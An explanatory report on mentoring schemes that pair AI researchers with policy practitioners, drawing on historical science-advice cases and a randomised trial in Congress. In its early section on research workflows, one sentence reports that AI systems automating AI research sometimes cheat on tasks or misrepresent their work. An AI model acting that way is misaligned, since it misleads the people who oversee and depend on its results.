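# Pairing technical AI researchers with policy practitioners for mutual mentoring

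## What does it mean to pair a technical AI researcher with a policy practitioner?

In AI policy, pairing means a planned arrangement that puts a technical researcher and a policy practitioner in repeated contact so that they learn from each other. The technical researcher builds, tests or studies machine learning systems or the chips they run on. The policy practitioner prepares, makes or carries out public decisions, and may be a legislator's aide, a civil servant, a regulator or a think-tank analyst. Contact ranges from a monthly call to a year working at the other person's workplace. Mutual mentoring is a narrower case where the two take turns as mentor and mentee, as in the University of Oxford's *OPEN Peer Mentoring Scheme*. Universities and governments have run such arrangements in health, policing and environmental policy for longer than in AI, so most of what we know about them comes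 from those fields.

### Two working weeks

AI research runs in a loop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, which then suggest new ideas. Ethan Perez, one of ten AI safety researchers interviewed in about 2022 for *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, described spending a month or so reading and talking to settle on a project, then one to six months coding and running experiments, then about a month writing a paper and submitting it to a conference. During a project, he liked to build something during the day, run it overnight and look at the result in the morning. The product is usually a paper or software, and the readers are mostly other researchers. The research succeeds if its results hold up and others build on them.

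Those interviews predate coding agents, and the hours spent typing have since fallen. In sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, though many of those people were presumably not researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that carry out major parts of AI research but sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Somebody has to catch these problems, and Chan and colleagues expect human effort to move towards checking.

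A staffer, who researches issues and drafts text for a legislator or committee, has a more fragmented week. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* (Nickelson) describes a roboticist's year in the office of US Senator Ben Ray Luján, arranged by TechCongress, a fellowship that places technologists in Congress. Committee work took most of her time. For each hearing, the team spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, reviewed the senator's record on the issue, and condensed it all into a few pages and a line of questioning that would fit into five minutes. The rest of her time went to bills, oversight letters and talking points. News could disrupt any of these plans, as it did when thieves stole $400,000 worth of lobsters from a trucking company.

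Staffers also cover many issues. In Statecraft's *How a Congressional Office Actually Works*, Baillee Brown, who worked for Representative Scott Peters for ten years, recalls handling eight issue areas at once, including housing, tax and immigration, on a legislative team of four or five. In an office like that, AI is only part of one person's job. Staffers write mainly for the member, and their work succeeds if the member is prepared for the hearing, knows how to vote and can explain the vote to constituents. British civil servants write for ministers. The University of Oxford describes the work of the country's roughly 32,000 policy officials as developing strategy, ensuring democratic accountability and overseeing delivery.

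According to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), scientists want an accurate understanding of the world, while policymakers want a practical response to a particular issue. Scientists also talk in probabilities, while policymakers prefer certainties. The Council admits that these contrasts are oversimplified. The difference in speed is harder to dispute. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, reports that academic research typically takes years, while a policymaker's chance to act may last weeks or months. AI research is faster, but even the quickest project Perez described, at about three months, would be too slow to inform a hearing next week.

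### What each side has to learn first

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A computer combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which software runs the model on a huge body of examples, measures how far off each output is, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. One of Nickelson's tasks was to explain why companies spend millions guarding "a bunch of numbers". They do so because anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it.

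Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight per fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

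An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers fix a set of tasks, run the model on them and score the results. The score holds for those tasks under those conditions and may not carry over to ordinary work, a point Chan and colleagues make about tests of AI research ability. The word can cause confusion because civil servants normally use it to mean a study of whether a scheme worked, which is better called a programme evaluation.

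On the policy side, much depends on the legal form an idea takes. Suppose a researcher thinks that developers should test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. In the US Congress, a member would introduce this as a bill. A committee might hold a hearing and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Both chambers have to pass the same wording before it goes to the president, and most bills never get that far. A law on a technical subject often leaves the detail to an agency, which drafts a rule, takes public comments and issues a final version that binds companies. The agency can usually issue guidance more quickly, describing what good testing looks like, but guidance generally doesn't have the force of law. In Britain, most successful bills start in a government department, where civil servants develop the policy and ministers decide.

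On any of these routes, someone has to decide which models count as powerful, which tests count, and who sees the results. A researcher who gets involved after those decisions are made has mostly missed the chance to help.

### Where they meet, for how long, and who teaches

The UK government keeps two lists of schemes, the *Directory of exchange schemes from academia to policy* and the *Directory of exchange schemes from policy to academia*. Officials sort the entries into secondments and fellowships, "capacity building", and internships. These categories probably help applicants, but capacity building includes a three-day autumn school, an eight-week course and six months of mentoring, which are very different ways of learning. It is more useful to compare schemes by where they take place, how long they last and who teaches whom. The entries on teaching below are interpretations of the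 official descriptions, which seldom cover it directly.

| Arrangement | Where they meet | How long | Who teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fundamentals, Imperial College London | A weekly half-day class | 8 weeks | Researchers teach civil servants |
| Royal Society Pairing Scheme | Westminster, with an optional return visit to the scientist's institution | 1 week | Both, if the return visit happens |
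| Policy Fellowship, University of Cambridge | One-to-one meetings on visits to Cambridge | Up to 5 days in the first year; 2 years in the network | Mostly researchers |
| Visiting Fellowship, University of Oxford | A university department | 7 months | Both: the visitor explores policy questions and advises researchers on policy engagement |
| Thematic Research Leads | UK Parliament, 3 days a week | About 2 years | The researcher brings expertise and learns Parliament by working there |

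An asterisk in the directories marks schemes open to both academics and officials, but the participants don't necessarily teach each other. The Expert Exchange Programme has an asterisk because the science department both brings in outside experts and sends out its own staff, and these two groups may never meet.

The length of a pairing matters because a short series of meetings produces contacts and ideas more readily than understanding. *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England* (Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver, 2025) examines a programme that five universities ran with government and parliamentary partners, in policy areas well beyond AI. Some officials who visited a series of academics found the conversations mind-expanding. Another compared them to "speed-dating academics", good for ideas but not for thinking a problem through.

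In government AI institutes and on co-authored papers, researchers and practitioners learn from each other while working on a shared task, so nobody needs to schedule teaching. This may not be a disadvantage, since the part of CAPE that participants most consistently liked was the funding for joint projects.

### Consultation, lobbying and supervision

In a consultation, only one side supplies knowledge. An academic told Mäkelä and colleagues about a policy body that had acted as a "knowledge-taker". Its staff would explain what they were working on, ask to hear more, and sometimes turn the answer into a briefing. They were in contact repeatedly, as in a pairing, but the academic was never the learner.

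Mutual mentoring differs from lobbying in its purpose, which can be hard to see. Suppose a chip engineer's employer sends her to see the same staffer every month. She explains how data centres work, he explains how the committee works, and both learn something. This looks like mutual mentoring until a fact comes up that would hurt the company's position on a bill, because a mentor would volunteer it. One practical test comes from Nickelson, who sometimes asked lobbyists technical questions that showed their company was not really trying to solve the problem. The test won't settle every case, since academics have interests too, and the National Research Council lists perceived career interests among the things that damage researchers' credibility.

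A fellowship from the Open Innovation Team, a UK government unit, is the borderline case between supervision and mentoring. Over six months, part time, a civil servant researches a question from their own policy area "under the supervision of an academic mentor" and produces an output. An ordinary supervisor has authority over the junior person's work, but here the civil servant has a job and a boss elsewhere, so the academic has little authority and "mentor" is a fair word. The academic and the civil servant never swap roles, though, so the mentoring goes in only one direction.

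### Three ways to use research

Whether a pairing has worked depends partly on what counts as using research. The National Research Council takes its categories of use from the sociologist Carol Weiss. Instrumental use means applying findings directly to a decision. Conceptual use means that research changes how people think about a problem or its possible solutions. Tactical use means using research to defend or attack a position, typically one already taken.

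Suppose an evaluation shows that a model can talk a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A regulator uses the result instrumentally if they add that test to a list of required checks. A staffer who had thought of AI mainly as a source of biased hiring decisions uses it conceptually if it makes them worry about misuse as well. A senator who has backed a testing bill for a year uses it tactically if they cite it at a hearing to support the bill.

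The best count of how often each happens comes from childhood obesity policy. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* covers 786 bills, hearings and floor debates in the US Congress from 2000 to 2014, along with interviews with 12 staffers. It counts 6,684 uses of research evidence and classes 68% as conceptual, 13% as instrumental and 12% as tactical.

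The conceptual share is somewhat doubtful. The researchers inferred conceptual use when a speaker gave the evidence before the conclusion, and suspected tactical use when the conclusion came first, but a skilled speechwriter can use either order. In 73% of the conceptual cases, the speaker was also trying to persuade other policymakers, which is close to tactical use. The low instrumental figure seems more reliable, and it fits the National Research Council's view that direct application of findings to decisions is uncommon. The Council also warns that the boundaries between the categories are blurry, and that users themselves probably can't say which kind of use they are making.

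Tactical use has a bad reputation among scientists, but the Council partly defends it, arguing that opponents find evidence-based arguments harder to ignore. Conceptual use is not always benign either. Weiss pointed out that half-true and oversimplified ideas spread in the same way as sound ones, and called the result "endarkenment".

This makes pairings hard to evaluate. If they mainly change how people frame a problem, checking for changed laws will miss the effect, and simply asking participants whether their thinking has changed will tend to overstate it.

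### The case for pairing, and the main doubt

The argument for pairing is that each side knows things the other can't quickly learn by reading, because much of that knowledge is never written down. A researcher may know which impressive test score would drop sharply if someone reworded the questions, and a staffer may know why a committee chair will never schedule a certain bill. Mäkelä and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, and their interviewees reported gaining it particularly through sustained contact in joint projects, placements inside government and long series of events. Policymakers also want more from researchers than findings. *Galvanizers, Guides, Champions, and Shields* (Haynes, Gillespie and colleagues, 2011) examines how public health policymakers use the researchers themselves, and its title lists four of the roles.

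The speed of AI progress is a further reason for pairing. Chan and colleagues observe that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that faster progress could leave them even less prepared. A briefing on what models can do may be out of date within months, but a researcher whom the practitioner can call can correct it.

A good written briefing might work as well as pairing. The congressional researchers found that junior staff, who are short of time, respond to brief, plainly written summaries that state their relevance, while committee staff prefer in-depth analyses and recognised experts. For many offices, then, a document may be enough. However, *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cites a long line of work showing that dissemination alone does not change policy. That doesn't establish that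 pairing works better. Oliver and colleagues identified 1,923 activities that promote contact between research and policy, found programme evaluations for about 6% of them, and did not find one robust study that convincingly showed an effect on decision-makers' use of evidence. In the obesity study, legislators and staffers shared knowledge best in groups of five to seven, and groups with only one or two legislators did relatively poorly. This gives some support to small seminars over pairs, but it bears on pairing only loosely because the study concerned policymakers talking among themselves.

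The other option is a permanent hire. A member of CAPE's own delivery team wondered how critical academic engagement was for needs that "a little bit more internal capacity development" might meet. A researcher on the payroll stays after a six-month scheme would have ended, and learns procedure by working within it. But someone who leaves research for government starts to fall behind a field that changes monthly. A large department could well do better to hire, but an office with four or five legislative staff is unlikely to spare a post for AI and could well do better to borrow a researcher.

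Mäkelä and colleagues describe CAPE's activities, especially the fellowships, as resource-intensive, but found no evidence that the programme had affected policy processes or outcomes. Its organisers had not designed it to show which activities produce which effects, and Oliver and colleagues could not tell from the wider evidence either. They add that the scarcity of findings on policy impact does not prove that the activities fail.

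## What did earlier partnerships between scientists and governments show?

Long before AI was a policy issue, governments brought in scientists to advise on air defence, nuclear weapons and new technology in general. In each of the five cases here, scientists and officials worked together on real decisions and left records of how it went, though none was a mentoring scheme. All five are famous, and few people write about committees that were ignored, so these cases can show how advice succeeds or fails but not how often.

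### One adviser or several

In 1934 the British Air Ministry set up a scientific committee to study defence against bombers. Henry Tizard, a chemist, chaired it, and the ministry's director of scientific research, Harry Wimperis, worked alongside him. The committee backed radar early, and by the Battle of Britain in mid-1940 the Royal Air Force had built it into the country's air defences.

Frederick Lindemann, a physicist and friend of Winston Churchill, also sat on the committee but had other priorities, such as air-to-air bombing. The other members outnumbered and overruled him, according to The Spectator's *Salesmen in Power* (1961). Churchill became prime minister in 1940 and made Lindemann his personal adviser. When Tizard and Lindemann clashed again, over the bombing of Germany, Tizard lost, according to Memex's *The culture crosser*.

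The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow made this story famous in his 1960 lectures at Harvard, published as *Science and Government*. He argued that Lindemann's estimates of what bombing would achieve were badly wrong, and cited the post-war bombing survey as evidence (The Harvard Crimson, *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy*, 1960). He concluded that no government should again have a single "scientific overlord".

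People who had been there objected to Snow's account. The radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt called it "nonsense" and insisted that Lindemann had supported radar all along, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. In a reply covered in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow conceded that Lindemann may have seen the importance of radar from the start, but maintained that he nearly wrecked it by putting his own gimmicks first. Snow also had a political interest in the subject. In the two years before the Harvard lectures, he helped draft a science policy for the Labour opposition, according to Lisa Jardine's account in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Patrick Blackett, who had served on Tizard's committee, was also in the drafting group.

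The Spectator (1962) complained that the row over personalities had obscured Snow's real question of whether any one scientist should be a government's supreme adviser. Snow's argument doesn't depend on Lindemann's character. On the committee, colleagues who understood the science could outvote Lindemann when they thought he was wrong. Once he was advising Churchill privately, he had to convince only Churchill, who couldn't check the calculations.

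### Scientists in the White House

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the White House's only source of independent scientific advice was a low-profile committee attached to an office for war production. Within a month, according to a paper in the Ford Library, President Eisenhower had moved the committee into the White House and made its new chairman, James Killian of MIT, the first presidential science adviser. The committee, which became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), had about twenty members, and several hundred other scientists served on its panels. *Advice and Dissent* describes its main purpose as providing a check on the sometimes self-serving recommendations of government agencies.

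The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear weapons, and the Department of Defense both opposed a nuclear test ban as an isolated measure. In April 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) concluded that a halt after that year's tests would be to America's technical advantage, and its chairman, James Killian, passed the report to a cabinet committee, according to a declassified document in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights group. Killian also belonged to the small group of officials who prepared test-ban decisions for the president. Without him, nearly all the scientists with a say would have worked for the two agencies that opposed a ban.

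Even a group of twenty advisers can lack expertise it needs. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) notes that physicists dominated PSAC and that it had no seismologist until 1962, although the argument over a test ban was largely about how to tell explosions from earthquakes. Officials also had limited time for the advice. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe wrote a fifteen-page report, half of it about detecting tests. The National Security Council discussed it for 45 minutes and spent about five of them on detection.

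Access also didn't guarantee agreement. According to WordDisk's *President's Science Advisory Committee*, PSAC advised Kennedy against a crewed Moon landing because of the cost, and he went ahead anyway. Kennedy had reasons for going that physicists were no better placed to weigh than he was, so his decision wasn't a failure of the advice.

### A technical question at Geneva

The historian Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that in 1958 Eisenhower refused to open political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed on how to detect cheating. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that July. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the American experts beforehand that their mission was "purely technical". Washington would decide whether a particular detection system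 was good enough. The Soviet side brought a senior diplomat, while the American diplomats present were junior advisers.

The hardest problem was underground explosions. Distant instruments can pick them up only through seismic waves, which look much like those of small earthquakes. The experts had data from just one, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The number of listening posts the world needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to catch:

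- Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts.
- The Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 posts. By Western estimates, these would identify 5% of one-kiloton explosions, 50% at five kilotons and 90% at twenty.
- William Penney, a British physicist, presented a compromise of about 170 land posts and some ships, which would work well down to about five kilotons.

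Seismology can't determine whether a country can tolerate missing a three-kiloton test. That depends on what a cheating country could learn from the test and how much risk of getting caught would deter it. James Fisk, who led the Western delegation, tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk in Penney's system, but according to Jacobson and Stein he couldn't get an assurance. He also suggested that the report list all three systems with their strengths and weaknesses, but the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only one system. On 11 August the two sides settled on a version of Penney's, and a figure of 170 to 180 posts remained the basis of negotiations for three years. In effect, scientists with very limited instructions had decided how much cheating the United States would tolerate. Many of the Western scientists seem not to have realised at the outset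 that diplomats would negotiate from their report.

Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the delegation, was more positive about the conference. His *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes several of the technical agreements as Soviet political concessions. Fedorov's team had argued that instruments on the ground could collect enough radioactive debris, but Scoville thought they were really worried about spying from aircraft. They eventually accepted sampling flights, along with control posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection. On this view the conference went rather well, but both sides were still conducting a political negotiation in technical language.

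The agreement soon ran into difficulty because American underground tests that autumn suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Late in 1959 scientists from both sides met again to examine the new data, and Barth shows how they drew different conclusions from the same explosions. The Americans related seismic magnitude M to the yield Y in kilotons by M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists excluded readings they considered unreliable and arrived at M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. For a twenty-kiloton explosion the formulas nearly agree, giving about 4.95 and 5.07, but at one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than larger ones, so this gap greatly affected how many could be mistaken for a test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were above the one-kiloton level, while the Soviet scientists' final estimate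 was 3,000.

Every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. In the official records, Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists argued in bad faith, and no American instruction to emphasise disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that honest people could read them in the way that suited their government.

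In one encouraging case, politics did not shape the science. Albert Latter, an opponent of the ban, helped to develop a theory that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would produce much weaker seismic waves. This was awkward for supporters of a ban, including Bethe, but he accepted the theory and defended it to the Soviet delegation. Jacobson and Stein conclude that leaders should hear from several scientists rather than one and, ideally, watch those who disagree debate each other, because scientists' training obliges them to concede certain facts.

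Scientists and officials slowly learned from working together. At a later technical meeting, the American scientists insisted on recommending alternative systems instead of a single one. By the time Kennedy took office, some career diplomats had learned the basic science, and Kennedy studied it closely too. His administration largely stopped using scientists as negotiators and instead had them brief other delegations informally.

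Later experiments made detection look easier again. Jacobson and Stein judge the scientific work at Geneva to have been about as good as the data allowed, but they object to who chose the threshold. They also concede that without the conference the United States might never have entered negotiations. The treaty that followed in 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed no control posts.

### Who could shut them down

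PSAC depended on the president's goodwill. By the late 1960s, according to CAMD's *White House Office of S&T Policy*, White House political advisers worried that it put scientists' interests ahead of the president's, and some saw it as a lobby for research money. Then several members publicly opposed Nixon's defence programmes. He abolished the committee in early 1973, soon after winning re-election. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds research, took over the civilian work of the White House science office. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, which made it harder for a president to abolish, but he could still ignore its advice.

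Congress had already created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 to give early warning of the likely benefits and harms of new technologies. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress mainly wanted technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch. OTA's staff took requests from congressional committees and published about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Unlike PSAC, which mostly advised in private, OTA released its finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time. Instrumental use was uncommon, as in the obesity study. A report only occasionally had a clear effect on a decision in Congress, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*.

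Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and OTA, an easy target, closed at the end of September 1995. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported wide praise for its impartiality, and even a Republican congressman, Amo Houghton, praised its staff in *In Memoriam*. But Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman and historian of science, said in CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* that Speaker Newt Gingrich "had to cut something" and OTA had little political support. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still existed on paper but had no money (Graves and Schuman, 2019, *Fact Sheet*). Legislators tried to revive it every couple of years, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020). The fellowships of the American Association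 for the Advancement of Science, which place individual scientists in government offices, continued after OTA closed.

JASON nearly met the same fate. It is a group of academics, originally physicists, who have spent their summers since 1960 working on defence problems. They have security clearances and write mostly classified reports, so outsiders can't easily judge what they have achieved. They choose their own members. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that this stops politicians from packing the group with allies, but that demand for such independent advice is limited.

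In April 2019 the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract with the JASON advisory panel, and the decision became public at a congressional hearing (Aftergood, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, 2019). JASON chose its own members, but that did not protect its funding. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency, which also used JASON's work, quickly gave it a contract that ran until January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). Members of both parties protested the Pentagon's decision. By December, Congress had rejected the cancellation, moved the contract to a different Pentagon office and asked for new studies (FAS, 2019).

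The number of sponsors is a better explanation of which partnerships survived than secrecy or openness. PSAC advised mainly in private and closed after its members criticised the president in public. OTA published its work and closed without any such quarrel, while JASON worked mostly in secret and nearly closed. PSAC served the president and OTA served Congress, so in each case the main client could end the arrangement. JASON had a second customer with money and friends in Congress. Three cases can't prove the point, but it is easy to count how many separate sponsors would have to withdraw before an AI scheme closed.

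### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The biggest difference is who employs the experts. PSAC could draw on university scientists whose salaries didn't depend on whether the United States signed a test ban. Many of the experts on the most capable AI models work for the companies that build and sell them, which would have to obey any new rules. A panel of ten advisers gives less protection against biased advice than its size suggests if eight of them have worked for the same three companies.

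The nearest parallel is the weapons agencies. Jacobson and Stein found that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense employed the overwhelming majority of scientists involved in American security policy, and that most people's views shift towards their employer's. One remedy was to give other parts of government their own experts. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, created in 1961, had scientific advisers whose job was to look for workable agreements. The UK AI Security Institute similarly employs its own machine learning researchers. But while the president could order the Atomic Energy Commission to hand over its data, an AI company can generally keep its internal test results private unless a law or an agreement requires disclosure. Even an independent adviser may therefore have to work from whatever the company chooses to share.

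AI also changes faster. The experts at Geneva had to revise their estimates when new data came in, but the physics of an explosion stayed the same. A threshold for AI may need revising because the models themselves have changed.

Geneva's central problem does apply to AI. Suppose a legislator asks a technical researcher whether a company's safety tests are good enough. The researcher can estimate how often the tests would miss a dangerous ability and what it would take to miss fewer. But a researcher who alone decides how many misses the public should tolerate is making policy, and Fisk referred that kind of question to Washington.

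## Do schemes that match researchers with policymakers change what either side does?

The scientists and diplomats who worked on the test ban learned about each other's jobs by accident, and it took them years. Matching schemes try to speed this up. An organiser introduces a researcher to a policy practitioner they would probably never have met, and hopes that both will work differently afterwards. Participants usually say they enjoyed it, but it is much harder to find out whether they changed how they work. The best attempt so far is a randomised trial in the US Congress on child and family policy.

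### Six months of mutual mentoring at Oxford

Oxford's OPEN Peer Mentoring Scheme, run jointly with the UK Civil Service, takes researchers from every field, so AI is at most a small part of it. The 2026 cohort had 30 researchers and 30 policy practitioners. The University of Oxford describes the process like this:

1. Applicants say what they hope to get out of the scheme. They need some understanding of the other side's work but no experience of doing it.
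2. Two coordinators make a profile card for each person and share the cards. Everyone picks up to three people they would like to work with.
3. The coordinators propose pairs, taking these choices into account where they can.
4. Each pair has a 15-minute "chemistry" meeting. Within 24 hours, both people tell the coordinators whether they want to go ahead. If they don't, the coordinators may suggest someone else or offer a place in the next cohort.
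5. The whole cohort spends a day together in Oxford in January.
6. Each pair meets at least once a month until the end of June, online or in person. They also attend two online group meetings and a final networking event.

Although a fifteen-minute meeting is too short to tell whether two people will learn much from each other, it lets either of them easily decline the match. That is useful when neither has authority over the other and a bad match would otherwise end in cancelled meetings.

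The coordinators match people by career stage and by what they want to develop, not by subject. Naomi Waltham-Smith, a professor of music, got on so well with a peer mentor in the 2023 intake that the two agreed to continue for another academic year and comment on each other's work. Maria Calazza, a postdoctoral scientist in the 2025 intake, had expected to receive more help than she gave, but found the meetings "unexpectedly reciprocal".

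Around 200 researchers and practitioners have taken part since 2021. The university surveys them halfway through and at the end, but the scheme's page has quotations instead of survey results, and a recruitment page will naturally quote the happiest participants. The quotations show that some pairs get on and keep meeting, but not how many do, or whether anyone's research or policy work changed.

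### A week in Westminster

The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, has run a shorter scheme since 2001. Its *Trading places* (2025) reports that 30 scientists spent four days that March shadowing MPs, members of the House of Lords and civil servants, and that the parliamentarians were due to visit them later in the year. *New MPs, civil servants and scientists swap roles* (2026), also from the Royal Society, describes much the same arrangement with 31 scientists. Researchers in industry can apply for the 2027 scheme, so someone who trains models at an AI company would be eligible, but no one can take part twice.

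The week includes some teaching as well as shadowing. Government Science and Engineering's *Bringing Science and Policy Together* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants had to advise an imaginary minister on whether emerging technologies could help prevent whale strandings by 2035. They had little time, and had to consider alternatives, other departments and the press as well as the science. An official from the environment department said afterwards that they were more inclined to involve academics, because they now knew how much academics wanted to be involved.

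In 2025 the scheme paired John Collomosse, a professor of computer vision and AI, with the UK government team responsible for policy on AI and disinformation. This closely matched his work on tracing where images and other media come from. In the University of Surrey's *Week in Westminster bridges the research-policy gap* (2025), he says he met several people working on online harms legislation and learned how information passes between civil servants and ministers, and at what level to approach them. He advises other scientists to explain what is possible now and what may become possible later, and to leave out unnecessary technical detail so that the message stays clear when officials repeat it to decision-makers. The university interviewed only the scientists, so we don't know what the officials learned from him.

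Both participants in an earlier AI pairing have given accounts of it. *Royal Society Pairing Scheme* (Aylett, 2015) describes the week that Aylett, a professor who works on AI and robotics, spent with the Labour MP Ian Murray. She had applied because she worried that politicians would make policy about robots taking over the world and ignore existing problems with privacy and security. Murray admitted that he knew about robots and AI only from films. Aylett learned that he received 700 emails a day and that MPs got no training.

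She also learned that Parliament has an office that writes short briefings on scientific topics. She emailed to suggest one on AI and robotics, and a few weeks later someone rang to discuss what it might cover and said the office's board would consider it. This was the most concrete result of her week, and it came from finding out whom to write to rather than from anything she taught Murray. Murray was in his third year of the scheme and said it had improved his knowledge of subjects from carbon capture to AI, but he doesn't mention any decision that it changed.

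### Are the scientists just tourists?

Smith (2012) argues in *The scientist as political tourist* that a week in Westminster "smacks of political tourism". As a student in Australia, Smith spent five days in a federal MP's constituency office. This led to a three-year part-time job there, which taught him far more about politics than the first week had.

He also objects that the scheme sends scientists to Parliament to see politics and politicians to a laboratory to see science, as if each happened in one place. In his view, people also do politics in local councils, trade unions and pubs. The same problem arises with AI, because an MP who visits a university laboratory will see little of how companies train and test the largest models.

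The best reply is that the week is only meant to be a beginning. Smith's story supports this, since he got the job through the five days. An MP argues in Science in Parliament that young scientists who learn parliamentary procedure now will be better at engaging with policy when they later lead their fields. The MP adds that some earlier pairs went on to work together on local environmental issues.

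Smith wanted to know how many pairs had kept talking, which we can't learn from a few examples. He is right that four days can't teach anyone how political decisions get made. But Aylett did learn from her week where to send an idea, which is a reasonable result for four days.

### A randomised trial in Congress

People who volunteer for these schemes already care about research and policy, so they might have become more involved anyway. A trial accounts for this by randomly assigning some volunteers to the scheme and comparing them with the rest. Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran such a trial in the 116th Congress, which began in 2019, and reported it in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They believe it was the first trial of its kind there.

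A randomised trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which matches congressional offices with researchers on child and family policy. In an earlier pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. For the trial, the team recruited 96 offices and 226 researchers and randomised the two groups separately. Control offices received research material that was already public, and control researchers received a conventional training course on working with policymakers.

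The offices and researchers assigned to the scheme went through seven steps:

1. Project staff asked each office about its policy goals for the session.
2. They recruited researchers with relevant expertise.
3. They trained the researchers in how Congress works and in the rules on lobbying, which the scheme did not allow.
4. They went back to each office to find out what it needed soon.
5. They brought staffers together with a small team of researchers, where possible including people who had worked in the member's state.
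6. Straight after the meeting, they agreed on next steps and who would take them.
7. The researchers responded to further requests, for example by summarising studies, preparing testimony or reviewing the text of a bill.

The team surveyed staffers and researchers at the start and about six months later. They also checked the bills the offices introduced for references to research. In the six months after the scheme began, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of the 405 referred to research.

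| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Value offices placed on conceptual use of research | 7% higher than in control offices (p = 0.04) |
| Value offices placed on instrumental use | No detected difference (p = 0.77) |
| Value offices placed on tactical use | No detected difference (p = 0.36) |
| Offices introducing a child and family bill with research language | About 23% more than in the control group |
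| Offices introducing a child and family bill without it | About 21% fewer |
| Offices introducing any child and family bill | No detected difference |
| Researchers' knowledge of lobbying rules | Rose, while the control group's fell |
| Researchers' belief that policy work improves their research | Rose, while the control group's fell |
| Researchers' engagement with policymakers | Held steady, while the control group's fell |

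The scheme therefore seems to have changed how offices wrote these bills but not whether they wrote any. The paper's "23%" could be either a relative increase or a gap in percentage points. About 65% of all offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were the same size, a relative increase would mean about 72% of offices in the scheme did so, against 58% of the others, and a percentage-point gap would mean about 77% against 54%. Either would be a large effect for a few meetings and some follow-up.

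### How much does the trial prove?

The result for conceptual use is fragile. The team tested at least nine outcomes and reported no correction for multiple comparisons in its methods section. If the p-value of 0.04 is uncorrected, it would not be significant after a standard correction for just the three kinds of use, which would require a value below about 0.017. The difference is also small. Staffers answered on a five-point scale, so if the control offices averaged 4, a 7% increase would be less than a third of a point. Staffers who had just spent time with helpful researchers may also have felt obliged to say that research was valuable.

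The bills are better evidence because they are public documents rather than staffers' accounts of themselves. The two groups had also introduced similar bills in the six months before the trial. But the coders counted wording that called for new research as well as wording that referred to existing findings. A bill that funds a parenting programme because several good trials found that it worked would count. So would a bill that funds an untested programme and orders a study of it, even though research shaped only the first bill.

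*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) reports that, over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. This is a reason to care about wording, but it is a correlation. An experienced office with plenty of staff is probably better at both citing research and getting bills passed, and adding a citation to a weak bill may not help it. A bill's passage also doesn't show that it was good.

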